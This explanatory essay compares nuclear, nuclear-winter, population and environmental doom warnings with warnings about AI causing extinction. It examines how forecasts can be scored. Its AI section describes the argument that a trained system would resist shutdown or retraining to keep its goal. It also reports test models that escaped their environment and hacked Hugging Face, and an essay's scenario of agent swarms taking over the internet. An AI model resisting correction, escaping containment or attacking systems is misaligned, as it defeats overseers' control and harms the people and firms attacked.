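# Nuclear, environmental and population doom warnings compared with warnings about AI

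## What is being compared, and why do people compare it?

Since 1945, scientists and writers have repeatedly warned the public that human activity could cause death on a scale earlier generations never had to consider. Present arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) involve four such warnings: nuclear war, overpopulation, global warming and other environmental damage, and human extinction caused by AI itself. A warning is a public claim that a named danger will or may cause disaster unless something changes. Warnings are hard to judge afterwards because people who hear them may make changes that prevent the disaster.

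The nuclear warning is the oldest of the four, and its first version came from the people building the weapon. Just before the first test, in New Mexico in 1945, the physicist Enrico Fermi offered his colleagues a bet on whether the blast would ignite the atmosphere and, if it did, whether the fire would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. The bet was mischievous, according to The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* (2023), because the physicist Hans Bethe had calculated that such a fire was almost certainly impossible. The warning that lasted was about war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Once both held large arsenals, scientists and campaigners argued that a nuclear exchange would kill hundreds of millions of people and might end civilisation. In the 1980s atmospheric scientists added a warning about nuclear winter, the cooling and crop failure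 that would follow if soot from burning cities blocked the sunlight.

*The Population Bomb* (1968), which the Stanford University biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote with his wife, Anne Howland Ehrlich, is the best-known version of the population warning. Ehrlich predicted imminent famine at a time when the world had about three and a half billion people. He took the warning well beyond the book's readers by appearing on Johnny Carson's *Tonight Show* some 20 times between 1968 and 1981. The population has since passed eight billion, and the famines he predicted did not happen.

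Environmental warnings cover several different problems. Burning coal, oil and gas adds heat-trapping carbon dioxide to the air, and climate scientists warn that a hotter planet will bring higher seas, worse heatwaves and poorer harvests in many regions. In the 1970s chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone layer, which screens out ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to restrict these gases in 1987. Other warnings concern forests, species, minerals and pollution. Some environmental warnings have proved much more accurate than others.

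### The warning about AI

The AI warning needs more explanation, because nothing like the event it describes has ever happened. Engineers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs score well on the tasks they set, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. They can then test what the system does, but they only partly understand how it does it.

People who issue the warning argue that training may produce a system that pursues something its makers did not intend, so long as the behaviour scored well at the time. Whatever its goal, a system that plans ahead will then have a reason to avoid being switched off or retrained, since either would keep it from reaching that goal. Its supervisors can correct it while it is weaker than they are, but they may not be able to if it is more capable than they are at writing software, persuasion and scientific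 research. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. People would die because the system put land, energy and materials to other uses or treated human interference as an obstacle, not because it hated them.

Three more terms recur. Superintelligence is AI that surpasses humans at nearly all mental work. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build better AI, which then builds still better AI. Many people who warn about AI fear recursive self-improvement because it could leave less time to notice and correct mistakes.

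The science writer Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, traces the claim that AI could cause human extinction through the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and the public statements of Stephen Hawking. The claim gained new public backing in May 2023, when leading AI researchers and other public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. It begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," and goes on to name pandemics and nuclear war as risks of the same order, so the comparison with nuclear weapons was part of the warning itself. In October 2025 another open letter called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The letter listed "potential human extinction"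 among its concerns and had more than 1,500 signatories when BetaKit published *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*.

In 2026 more of the warnings came from inside the companies. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July, was signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable systems. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic, Dario Amodei. They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research and that progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow development if necessary. Gold (2026) noted in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that a week earlier OpenAI had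 disclosed that models under test had escaped their test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

The July statement does not mention extinction. The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), thought the omission was deliberate and wise, because it let people sign without endorsing any particular view of the danger. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), called it soft-pedalling. According to one count that Zvi reproduces, which uses staff numbers from LinkedIn, about 4% of employees across Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, and nearly 10% of those at Anthropic did.

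Some signatories attached blunter comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared AI that builds better AI to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction" and wrote that people must coordinate to survive.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained his decision on the social network X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Gambling with our lives* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune, put the audience for his posts at 100 million. But he was optimistic about coordination between companies, according to the Free Press Journal's *It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade*, though he thought preventing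 a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models.

After the resignation, Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected replies from people at the same companies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI did not know what probability to give to literal extinction but saw several ways for AI to go badly for humanity. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable". Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano, a long-standing safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near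 term.

Days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up the building of AI and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown a swarm of AI agents (programs that act on their own over many steps) striking targets nobody had given them. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and that governments then seek a worldwide agreement. On 13 October around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton, asked for an international body to oversee the containment of AI systems capable of cyberattacks. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, did not sign. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* notes that he has argued the recent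 incidents were mainly engineering failures. In November Amodei followed with an outline for legislation that includes speed limits on recursive self-improvement.

### Why people make the comparison

No one can run an experiment to settle the AI warning, so people look at how earlier warnings turned out. Sceptics mostly cite Ehrlich's warnings about overpopulation. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century’s Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) compares his statements with those of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of Soares's institute and the best-known proponent of the extinction claim, and concludes that history will prove both men equally wrong. The essay also argues that such fears do harm. Fear of overpopulation helped bring about forced sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China, and fear of AI, on this view, will lead to the deaths of patients whom AI-discovered drugs would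 have saved. A reader could reject the comparison between the two men and still worry about the harm that fear of AI might do.

Ehrlich's death on 13 March 2026, at 93, renewed the comparison. *America's worst public intellectual, RIP*, published in the newsletter Faster, Please!, asked readers to imagine a late-night host with an audience of 10 or 15 million interviewing Yudkowsky once or twice a year for a decade. The writer, who openly advocates AI, was not sure this would shift public opinion but did not like the idea.

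Defenders of the AI warning argue that some of the older warnings were right and that some disasters stayed small because people acted in time. They point out that nuclear arsenals were and are real, that the planet has warmed, and that chlorofluorocarbons damaged the ozone layer before governments restricted them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) takes a related position on AI. He rejects the picture of a roll of "cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and thinks the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do. If he is right, the absence of a disaster would not show that the warning was unfounded.

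Ball, another critic, objects more to the framing than to the probabilities. He thinks the AI industry has imposed this framing on everyone else, and he complains that journalists have hardly asked where the claims come from.

### What exactly is claimed

Much of this argument goes wrong early because the two sides compare claims that predict outcomes of different scales. Most claims fit one of four scales.

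| Scale of claim | What would happen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Local harm | Damage to a limited area or group, while society elsewhere carries on | The milder outcome in Fermi's bet, a fire confined to New Mexico |
| Mass death | Many millions die, but most of humanity and its institutions survive | Ehrlich's famines |
| Collapse of civilisation | States, trade and industry break down and do not soon recover; some people live on | The claim that a full nuclear exchange would end modern society |
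| Human extinction | Nobody survives | Yudkowsky's claim that "literally everyone on Earth will die" |

Even people on the same side refer to different rows, so it would be a mistake to put the following three estimates in one column. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is for the death of all humans. Soares describes experts as divided between those who put the chance of "destroying civilization" at 2–20% and those who put it at 90% or more. Christiano spoke of irreversible loss of control, which need not kill everyone. It would still count as an existential risk, a term that covers both human extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

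Claims also differ in kind. A forecast is a claim that something will happen, with or without a probability and a date. Hubinger's forecast has both. A projection is a claim about what will happen if certain conditions hold. For example, a climate scientist might calculate how much the planet will warm if emissions follow a particular path, without predicting that they will follow it. If emissions turn out lower and the planet warms less, the calculation may still have been right. The fair test is to run the model with the real emissions and compare the result with the actual warming. A scenario describes one course of events, offered as possible but not necessarily likely. Amodei's September essay contains one, in which a more capable swarm of agents takes over the internet within 6 to 12 months and does hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. He says this could happen but gives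 no odds. If it does not happen, he will not have made a false prediction, although readers may reasonably ask why he chose that scenario.

Some real warnings are hard to classify. Coxon's gives a date but no probability, and its "could" is compatible with almost any outcome. Yudkowsky's sentence about everyone on Earth describes the most likely result "of building a superhumanly smart AI", so it is a projection in form, and years in which nobody builds such a system do not test it. Ehrlich's line that the end would come "sometime in the next 15 years" had no such condition. Pessimists Archive treats Yudkowsky's and Ehrlich's statements as the same kind.

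The scale of a predicted disaster matters most when people tally which past predictions came true. If a writer predicts that famine will kill 100 million people in a decade and 5 million die, anyone can look up the figures and see that the prediction was too high by a factor of 20. Unlike a prediction of mass death, a prediction of extinction can't be partly right, and if it came true nobody would be left to record it. Any list of past extinction predictions will therefore contain only failures and open cases, however great the danger really was.

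A nuclear war that killed 500 million people would prove a prediction of mass death right and a prediction of extinction wrong, since more than nine in ten people would still be alive. Because extinction includes mass death, it can never be the more probable of the two, and evidence for a prediction of mass death may do little to support a prediction of extinction.

Forecasts given as probabilities are harder still to score. In September 2026, one person might put the chance of extinction by AI within ten years at 10%, Hubinger's lower bound, and another might put it at 0.1%. If humanity is still here in September 2036, the first will have given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99.9%. The ratio is about 0.9, so ten years of survival should lower a neutral observer's odds that the more worried person was right by only about a tenth. Had the first person said 99%, the same ten years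 would lower those odds by a factor of about 100. Stewart Brand, once a supporter of Ehrlich, has asked how many years the world must go on not ending before a prophet of doom admits that the reasoning was wrong. One missed deadline is nearly enough if the prophet said 99% by a stated date, but it would take a good many if the prophet said 10%.

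## Were the forecasts of nuclear war wrong, or was the world lucky?

The nuclear warning has had longer to come true than the other three. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, though several eminent people gave odds or deadlines that implied one probably would. Some of those forecasts were clearly wrong, and others depended on conditions that were never met. Bertrand Russell's odds of 1963, the most famous of the forecasts, were probably too pessimistic, but the evidence against them is weaker than it looks.

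### Whether the air would burn

Physicists settled one nuclear fear by calculation. The fire in Fermi's bet could spread only if nitrogen nuclei in the air fused, much as hydrogen nuclei do in the sun, and released enough heat to make their neighbours fuse too. Edward Teller raised the possibility in 1942. Bethe and others then compared how fast fusing nitrogen would produce energy with how fast the hot air would radiate it away. The losses were larger, so any such reaction would die out. Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, describe this as apparently the first scientific concern that nuclear weapons might end humanity, and say scientists quickly dismissed it. Teller and two colleagues still recommended more work when they wrote up the calculation in 1946, because the experimental data were poor.

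The likelihood of nuclear war depended on what leaders and officers would do in a crisis, so anyone who estimated it had to rely on judgement.

### What the warnings claimed

In 1955 Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists issued a manifesto warning that a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race". They had radioactive fallout in mind, not soot. They wrote that a minority would die at once and the majority slowly, of disease. Their projection was hedged, and it remains untested because no country has fought such a war.

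Russell was bolder when he spoke for himself. *Prospects of Peace*, a news report from June 1952, reports that he put the odds at six to four on another world war. In February 1958 he gave humanity an even chance of existing in 40 years' time, according to an Associated Press item reprinted in the International Socialist Review (1958). The Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 131490* (2017) quotes a letter of August 1959 in which he denied having said that the human race would "most likely" die out by the end of the century, and insisted he had said the chances were even.

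By October 1961 Bertrand Russell was telling a crowd in Trafalgar Square that they would be lucky if any of them were alive in a year. The interviewer for Playboy's *Bertrand Russell* (1963) began by reminding him of this. Russell replied that the world had indeed been lucky, and that the human race might well be extinct before the century ended. "Speaking as a mathematician", he put the odds at "about three to one against survival", but he gave no calculation. When the interviewer asked how much damage a war would do, he called himself uninformed and offered only a minimum of half the people of America and Russia, and everyone in Western Europe and Britain. That was roughly 500 million people at the time, or about one in six of those alive, which would be mass death but not extinction.

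C. P. Snow was an English novelist who had trained as a scientist and spent 20 years as a government official. In *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science* (1960), he warned that the arms race would accelerate unless the powers accepted restrictions on nuclear weapons, starting with an agreement to stop tests. China and several other states would then have a stock of bombs within six years at most, and within ten years "some of those bombs are going off". He called that outcome a certainty.

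Snow argued that scientists knew from experience how many people and how much engineering a country needed to build a bomb, and knew from statistics that if enough states made enough weapons, some would explode through accident, folly or madness. The statistical point is sound, since even a small constant risk adds up to near-certainty over enough years, but it doesn't establish when a weapon would explode.

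Events fit neither of Snow's alternatives. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but they kept testing underground and the arms race continued. China tested a bomb in 1964, within Snow's six years, but several other states had not followed by 1966. American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, scattering plutonium but causing no nuclear explosion. It is fairer to call the forecast wrong, because most of what Snow expected without an agreement, except for the explosions, happened despite the partial ban. His defenders can still say that the ban was the agreement he had asked for.

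### Working through Russell's odds

Russell's 1963 odds of three to one against survival mean a 25% chance of surviving the 37 years to the end of the century. If the risk is the same every year, that implies a 3.7% risk of extinction each year, since 0.963 multiplied by itself 37 times is about 0.25. His even odds of 1958 imply only 1.7%, so his estimate of the yearly risk had more than doubled in five years.

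| Risk of extinction each year | Chance of surviving 37 years, to 2000 | Chance of surviving 63 years, to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% (Russell's odds) | 25% | 9% |
| 1% | 69% | 53% |
| 0.1% | 96% | 94% |

If the yearly risk was 1%, humanity was about 5.6 times as likely to reach 2026 as it would have been under Russell's higher estimate. Someone who first thought the two estimates equally likely should now give the 1% figure about an 85% chance of being the better one. Someone who first favoured Russell's estimate by ten to one should still lean slightly towards it.

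That person might also find little comfort in the lower figure. At 1% a year, the chance of extinction at some point in those 63 years would have been 47%. Survival is weak evidence that the annual risk was even lower, because survival is only 1.8 times as likely at 0.1% a year as at 1%.

The calculation makes some questionable assumptions. Russell gave odds only to the end of the century, and over those 37 years alone the evidence favours 1% by less than three to one. The calculation also treats the yearly risk as constant, but the risk must have been higher in October 1962 than in, say, 1995. And some philosophers doubt that people can treat their own survival as evidence, since nobody could have observed the alternative.

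But the world has avoided nuclear war altogether, which is stronger evidence against Russell than survival alone. His own minimum estimate allows for wars that leave most people alive. If only half of nuclear wars would have killed everyone, the yearly risk of war must have been about 7% for his odds to hold, and the chance of 63 years without one would have been below 1%.

### How many countries would have the bomb?

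Governments made forecasts too, and these are easier to check. On 21 March 1963 President Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He then spoke of a possible world in the 1970s in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had nuclear weapons (Gard, 2012, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*). The figure of 25 was the top of a range he described as a possibility, though Beard and Bronson call his remark a prediction of perhaps 25 states. Kennedy was explaining why he kept seeking a test ban after a reporter raised the years of failure to agree one (*The President's News Conference*, 1963).

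Lavoy (2004), in *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*, traces the numbers to a secret study that the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had given Kennedy a month earlier. McNamara thought eight more states might acquire the bomb by 1973, with many others to follow as the cost fell by 50 to 80 per cent. The eight were China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. China had the bomb by 1973, and Israel almost certainly did. India tested a device in 1974, and South Africa built six bombs, which it later dismantled. The other four never built any. Beard and Bronson count ten states that have made nuclear weapons, out of as many as 56 that may at some time have been able to.

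A table in the same study rates how much each of 19 countries wanted the bomb, and these ratings have proved much more accurate. Three of the five countries rated "moderate" or higher now have nuclear weapons: France (which already had them), China and Israel. Of the other 14, only India does, and the study had described India's motivation as low but dependent on China. The frightening totals counted countries that could build a bomb, and most of those turned out not to want one badly enough to build it.

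American intelligence agencies moved towards the same view. In 1966, Lavoy reports, they named India as the only country likely to start a weapons programme in the next several years, though India had been running one in secret for over a decade. They thought Pakistan, Egypt and South Africa were the most likely to want weapons within ten years, and two of the three eventually built them. According to the Wilson Center, State Department analysts had worried wrongly about West Germany and Sweden, and with better reason about China and Pakistan. By 1985 the government's analysts had concluded that the incentives to build a bomb were weaker than they had once thought.

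Lavoy gives policy some of the credit, because the Johnson administration made stopping the spread of nuclear weapons a priority. The US Committee on Nuclear Proliferation had advised in the 1960s that a major effort could halt or slow it. Part of the gap between 25 states and ten may therefore exist because officials believed the forecast and acted on it.

### Luck and deterrence

Russell thought the world would most likely stumble into war by mistake. He told Playboy that a meteor might appear on a radar screen and "someone will press the button".

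On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles and told his superiors it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had probably caused the false reports. Three weeks earlier, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner, and relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were at their worst in years.

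The most frequently cited incident besides Petrov's happened during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. American ships were dropping small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. Its commander believed he was under attack and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, but another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Beard and Bronson point out that the episode remained largely unknown until 2002, so for 40 years people judged how dangerous the crisis had been without knowing one of its most alarming facts.

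Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983, rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union put some of its aircraft on alert, but historians still disagree about whether its leaders seriously feared that the exercise was cover for an attack. In *85 Seconds to Disaster*, the former Canadian MP Charlie Angus writes that the world "was almost ended twice" in 1983, which overstates the evidence. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might well have waited for ground radar to confirm the satellite warning.

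The case for luck depends on how likely incidents like these were to lead to nuclear war. If there had been three, each with a one in ten chance of leading to war, the chance of at least one war would have been 27%. With a one in a hundred chance each, it would have been 3%, and with even odds, 88%. Historians can find more incidents and describe them better, but they can't find these probabilities in an archive.

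People who think the world was more than lucky usually point to deterrence. Each side knew that the other could destroy it even after a surprise attack, so neither had a reason to attack first. An article in UnHerd gives the threat of mutual destruction as one reason why a forecast Russell made in 1950 failed. Russell had expected the century to end in extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government. That forecast was wrong, and the survivorship problem does not explain its failure, since people would have been alive to see two of the three outcomes. The article adds that a country needs a whole arsenal and the means to launch it, which most governments have not thought worth the trouble.

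The political scientist John Mueller goes further and doubts that the bomb was needed to keep the peace. He argues that leaders on both sides had already learned from the Second World War how destructive a major war would be, and that the Soviet Union never wanted another. If he is right, the yearly risk was low all along, and Russell mistook hostility for a readiness to fight.

Mueller's argument and the argument from deterrence both concern deliberate war. Russell had largely granted that point. Discussing Berlin in 1963, he called intention the least likely cause of war and misinterpretation the most likely. Deterrence gives leaders good reason not to attack, but it doesn't prevent false satellite warnings, and it makes a fast response seem vital to anyone who believes missiles are already on the way. Both sides may therefore be right, since deterrence probably kept deliberate war unlikely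 while the danger of accidental war stayed higher than most people knew.

### Estimates of the yearly risk

Most published estimates are lower than Russell's. Beard and Bronson cite a 2013 study that estimated a 61% chance of nuclear war between 1945 and 2011. Spread evenly over those years, that is about 1.4% a year, and it is the chance of any nuclear war, not of extinction. Beard and Bronson do not explain how the study reached its figure, and they say it is probably too early to tell what the chances really were.

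*Time to extinction of civilization*, an essay on the open-access site Wikiversity, gives a lower figure for a much worse event. It estimates an 11% chance over 40 years, or about 0.3% a year, of a war that kills 98% of humanity. The estimate is based on the 21 years between the Cuban missile crisis and the Soviet false alarm of 1983, and accounts for the time since then without another such incident.

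Two incidents in the 64 years since 1962 make one every 32 years. If one incident in ten leads to war, the risk is roughly 0.3% a year, and if one in two does, it is roughly 1.6%. Counting Able Archer as a third incident would raise these estimates by half. The method is reasonable, but a single interval between two incidents is very little data, and researchers still have to guess how often an incident leads to war.

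### The Doomsday Clock

The best-known indicator of nuclear danger is the Doomsday Clock of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine that veterans of the wartime bomb project founded in 1945. The artist Martyl Langsdorf drew the clock for a 1947 cover and set the hands at seven minutes to midnight because, she said, "it looked good to my eye". The editor moved them to three minutes in 1949, after the first Soviet test, and to two minutes in 1953, after both superpowers had exploded hydrogen bombs. The hands were farthest from midnight in 1991, at 17 minutes, when the Cold War ended.

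The Bulletin's Science and Security Board now sets the Clock each year, in consultation with a board of sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates. On 27 January 2026, the Science and Security Board moved it to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it had ever been (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, 2026). The board cited three regional conflicts involving nuclear powers, a growing Chinese arsenal and the coming expiry of New START, the last major treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons. It also cited climate change, biological threats and AI. It gave no probability for any of these. The next setting is due in January 2027 (Talker News, *Will the Doomsday Clock tick closer to midnight in 2027?*, 2026).

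The Bulletin's leaders have described the Clock in different ways. Rachel Bronson, Beard's co-author, was its chief executive when Esquire interviewed her for *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock* (2026), which first appeared in 2021. She said that the Clock represents the likelihood of a man-made global catastrophe, and also that it is "a judgment by experts", whom the Bulletin asks to set nuance aside and say whether things are getting better or worse. The Korea Times' *The Bulletin warns of global risks after Miwon Peace Prize win* (2026) reported that her successor, Alexandra Bell, said in September 2026 that the Clock assesses present conditions and does not predict the future.

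Bell's description is the safer one. Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again* quotes John Mecklin, the Bulletin's editor, as saying that the Clock's setting does not come from "some sort of equation", and concludes that the Clock measures how worried the board is. It also objects to putting nuclear war, which could happen within hours, on the same dial as the melting of Greenland's ice, which would take a century or more.

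The Doomsday Clock stood at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, about five times further from midnight than it is now. Its setting therefore can't be read as a measurement of how close the world is to catastrophe.

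## What became of the nuclear winter warning?

Russell's minimum toll for a nuclear war covered only America, Russia and Western Europe. Nuclear winter made the possible toll much larger, because smoke could ruin harvests in countries where no bomb had fallen. Scientists largely agree that enough soot high in the atmosphere would have this effect, but they still disagree about whether burning cities would send that much up.

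### From burning city to failed harvest

A nuclear explosion gives off a pulse of heat that can ignite flammable material kilometres away. The blast wave then breaks open buildings and starts more fires. Where fuel is dense and the weather is right, the fires can merge into a firestorm. Its rising hot air draws in wind from all sides and carries smoke upwards. The most important part of the smoke is soot, or black carbon, because it absorbs sunlight strongly.

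How long the smoke lasts depends on how high it rises. In the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, rain removes most smoke within days or weeks. The stratosphere, which begins about 7 km up at the poles and as high as 20 km at the equator, has almost no rain, so particles there last from one to several years. Soot can keep rising after it leaves the fire because it heats the surrounding air and rises with it, a process called self-lofting.

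A layer of soot in the stratosphere would spread around the hemisphere and shade the ground. Land would cool quickly and the oceans more slowly. Less water would evaporate from a cooler surface, so less rain would fall. Crops would then fail from frost, drought and lack of light.

The best established part of the nuclear winter theory is that particles high in the atmosphere block sunlight and cool the planet, because scientists have observed this after volcanic eruptions. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, satellites tracked its particles through the stratosphere, and the planet cooled by about half a degree. In the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a committee of American scientists judged that researchers can simulate the climate fairly well but know much less about how cities burn and how societies and ecosystems would respond.

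Researchers estimate the soot by multiplying four numbers: the area burned, the fuel on each square metre, the share of that fuel that burns, and the soot each burned kilogram produces. The National Academies committee cites a 1991 estimate that American cities hold 14 to 21 kg of fuel per square metre. The fires at Hiroshima covered about 12 square kilometres. An area that size with 20 kg of fuel per square metre would hold 240,000 tonnes. If all of it burned and 2% became soot, the fire would produce about 5,000 tonnes of soot.

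Recent nuclear winter studies typically assume about 50,000 tonnes per weapon, ten times as much. Some use larger bombs, but much of the difference comes from fuel, because the studies assume that the bombs hit crowded city centres with about 11 tonnes of fuel per inhabitant. When researchers checked that method in Washington, DC, they found 3 to 38 tonnes per person, depending on the district.

### Sagan's campaign

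Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out in 1982 that smoke from a nuclear war could darken the sky. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan worked out the consequences in *Nuclear Winter*, which Science published in December 1983. They calculated that a war of several thousand megatons could reduce daylight to a few per cent of normal and lower land temperatures to between −15 and −25°C. They also found that 100 megatons exploded over cities, less than 1% of the world's arsenals at the time, might keep land below freezing for months, even in summer.

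Their model represented the atmosphere as a single column of air over land, with no winds or oceans. They acknowledged that heat from the oceans would reduce the cooling, especially near coasts.

Before Science published the results, Sagan, an astronomer whom millions knew from the television series *Cosmos*, described them on 30 October in Parade, a Sunday newspaper magazine, and the next day at a conference in Washington. Three weeks later ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. Paul Ehrlich and his co-authors wrote in a companion paper in Science that human extinction could not be excluded. Sagan then argued in Foreign Affairs that the superpowers should cut their arsenals below the level that could cause a nuclear winter.

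In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research, reported milder results, also in Foreign Affairs, from a three-dimensional model that included winds and the heat stored in the oceans. They found that a summer war would cool northern land by roughly 10 to 15°C, which they thought closer to autumn than to winter. They gave the original apocalyptic conclusions a "vanishingly low level of probability". But cooling of that size in July would still destroy crops, and they thought hunger might threaten more people than the bombs.

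Smoke height remained a weak point. In *Smoke-Plume Distributions above Large-Scale Fires*, Haselman, Penner and Edwards (1986) noted that smoke at some heights might warm the surface instead of cooling it.

### The oil fires in Kuwait

In January 1991, as Iraq threatened to destroy Kuwait's oil wells, Sagan warned that smoke from burning wells might rise high enough to disrupt farming across much of South Asia. He compared the possible effects with those of the 1815 Tambora eruption, after which Europe and North America had a year without a summer. Iraqi forces set fire to 610 wells, tanks and refineries the following month.

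The harvests did not fail. Using measurements from two research aircraft in May and June, Hobbs and Radke (1992) reported in *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires* that the smoke absorbed 75 to 80% of the sunlight in parts of the Gulf. They never found smoke above 6 km, and the stratosphere there began at about 13 km. The fires gave off about a twentieth of the soot that some worst-case predictions had assumed, and clouds and rain probably removed the particles within days. In *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995), Sagan listed the forecast among his own mistakes.

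The forecast for the oil well fires was bad, but other researchers had predicted that the fires would be too weak to push smoke high. Each well burned separately in open desert, under stable layers of air that trapped the smoke. A firestorm in a city would release far more heat over a continuous area.

The measurements indicate that the latest nuclear winter calculations had probably overestimated the soot from burning petroleum. The calculations had used a figure of 3 to 10% for the share of burning petroleum that becomes soot. Hobbs and Radke measured 0.3 to 0.6% in the combined smoke, and 1.6 and 2.8% over two burning pools of oil, which they thought a better guide to wartime fires. But petroleum supplied about 34% of the soot in the calculations, so even if burning oil made none, the total would fall by only about a third.

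The Kuwait smoke was also slightly darker than the models assumed for the smoke of burning cities, absorbing 40 to 50% of the light it intercepted.

### Smaller wars and larger famines

In 2007 Alan Robock of Rutgers University, Toon and colleagues used modern climate models to revive the warning, this time for a much smaller war. They assumed that India and Pakistan exploded 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs over cities and that 5 million tonnes of soot rose high into the atmosphere. In their simulations, average global temperature fell by about 1.25°C and had not recovered ten years later. In a companion study of war between the United States and Russia, 150 million tonnes of soot lowered the temperature by 7 to 8°C.

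Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) added harvests, fisheries and livestock. They projected that more than 2 billion people could die after a large war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia, mostly from hunger. These figures assume that countries stop trading food and that a given amount of soot, such as 150 million tonnes, reaches the stratosphere. The study did not test whether a war would put that much soot there.

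In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, simulated the fire from a single bomb in detail, then scaled the result up to the same war of 100 bombs. In their simulation, only about 0.2 million tonnes of soot reached the stratosphere, a twenty-fifth of what Robock and Toon had assumed, and there was no significant global cooling.

Robock and Toon objected that Reisner had simulated a bomb falling on a thinly built suburb of Atlanta and had stopped the simulation too early. The Los Alamos team replied that more fuel did not change its conclusion. A group at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, then varied the intensity of the fires. According to the National Academies committee's summary of that work, smoke that rose only 2 to 4 km had a negligible effect on the climate, but the effect grew as hotter fires sent more smoke to higher altitudes.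 Different assumptions about fuel and fire could therefore explain why the Los Alamos team disagreed with Robock and Toon.

### Have observations refuted the models?

In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), Ben Landau-Taylor writes that the nuclear winter models "have not held up well to empirical verification" and gives two examples. Smoke from the 1991 Kuwait oil fires did not rise as predicted, and smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 reached the stratosphere but vanished much sooner than the models predicted.

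His first example disproves Sagan's forecast about Kuwait and shows that a large, black cloud of smoke will not always rise higher on its own, but it does not show what smoke does once a fire has carried it to 10 or 12 km.

On 12 August 2017 wildfires in British Columbia did carry smoke into the stratosphere. Yu, Toon and colleagues tracked it by satellite as it rose from 12 to 23 km within two months (*Black carbon lofts wildfire smoke high into the stratosphere*, 2019). Their model reproduced the rise if 2% of the smoke was soot. Without heating by soot, the simulated smoke soon drifted towards the pole and sank out of the stratosphere. Researchers had predicted in the 1980s that heated smoke would rise in this way, and Toon said in CIRES's *Persistent Plume* (2019) that no one had observed it before. Landau-Taylor mentions that the smoke reached the stratosphere but leaves out this successful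 prediction.

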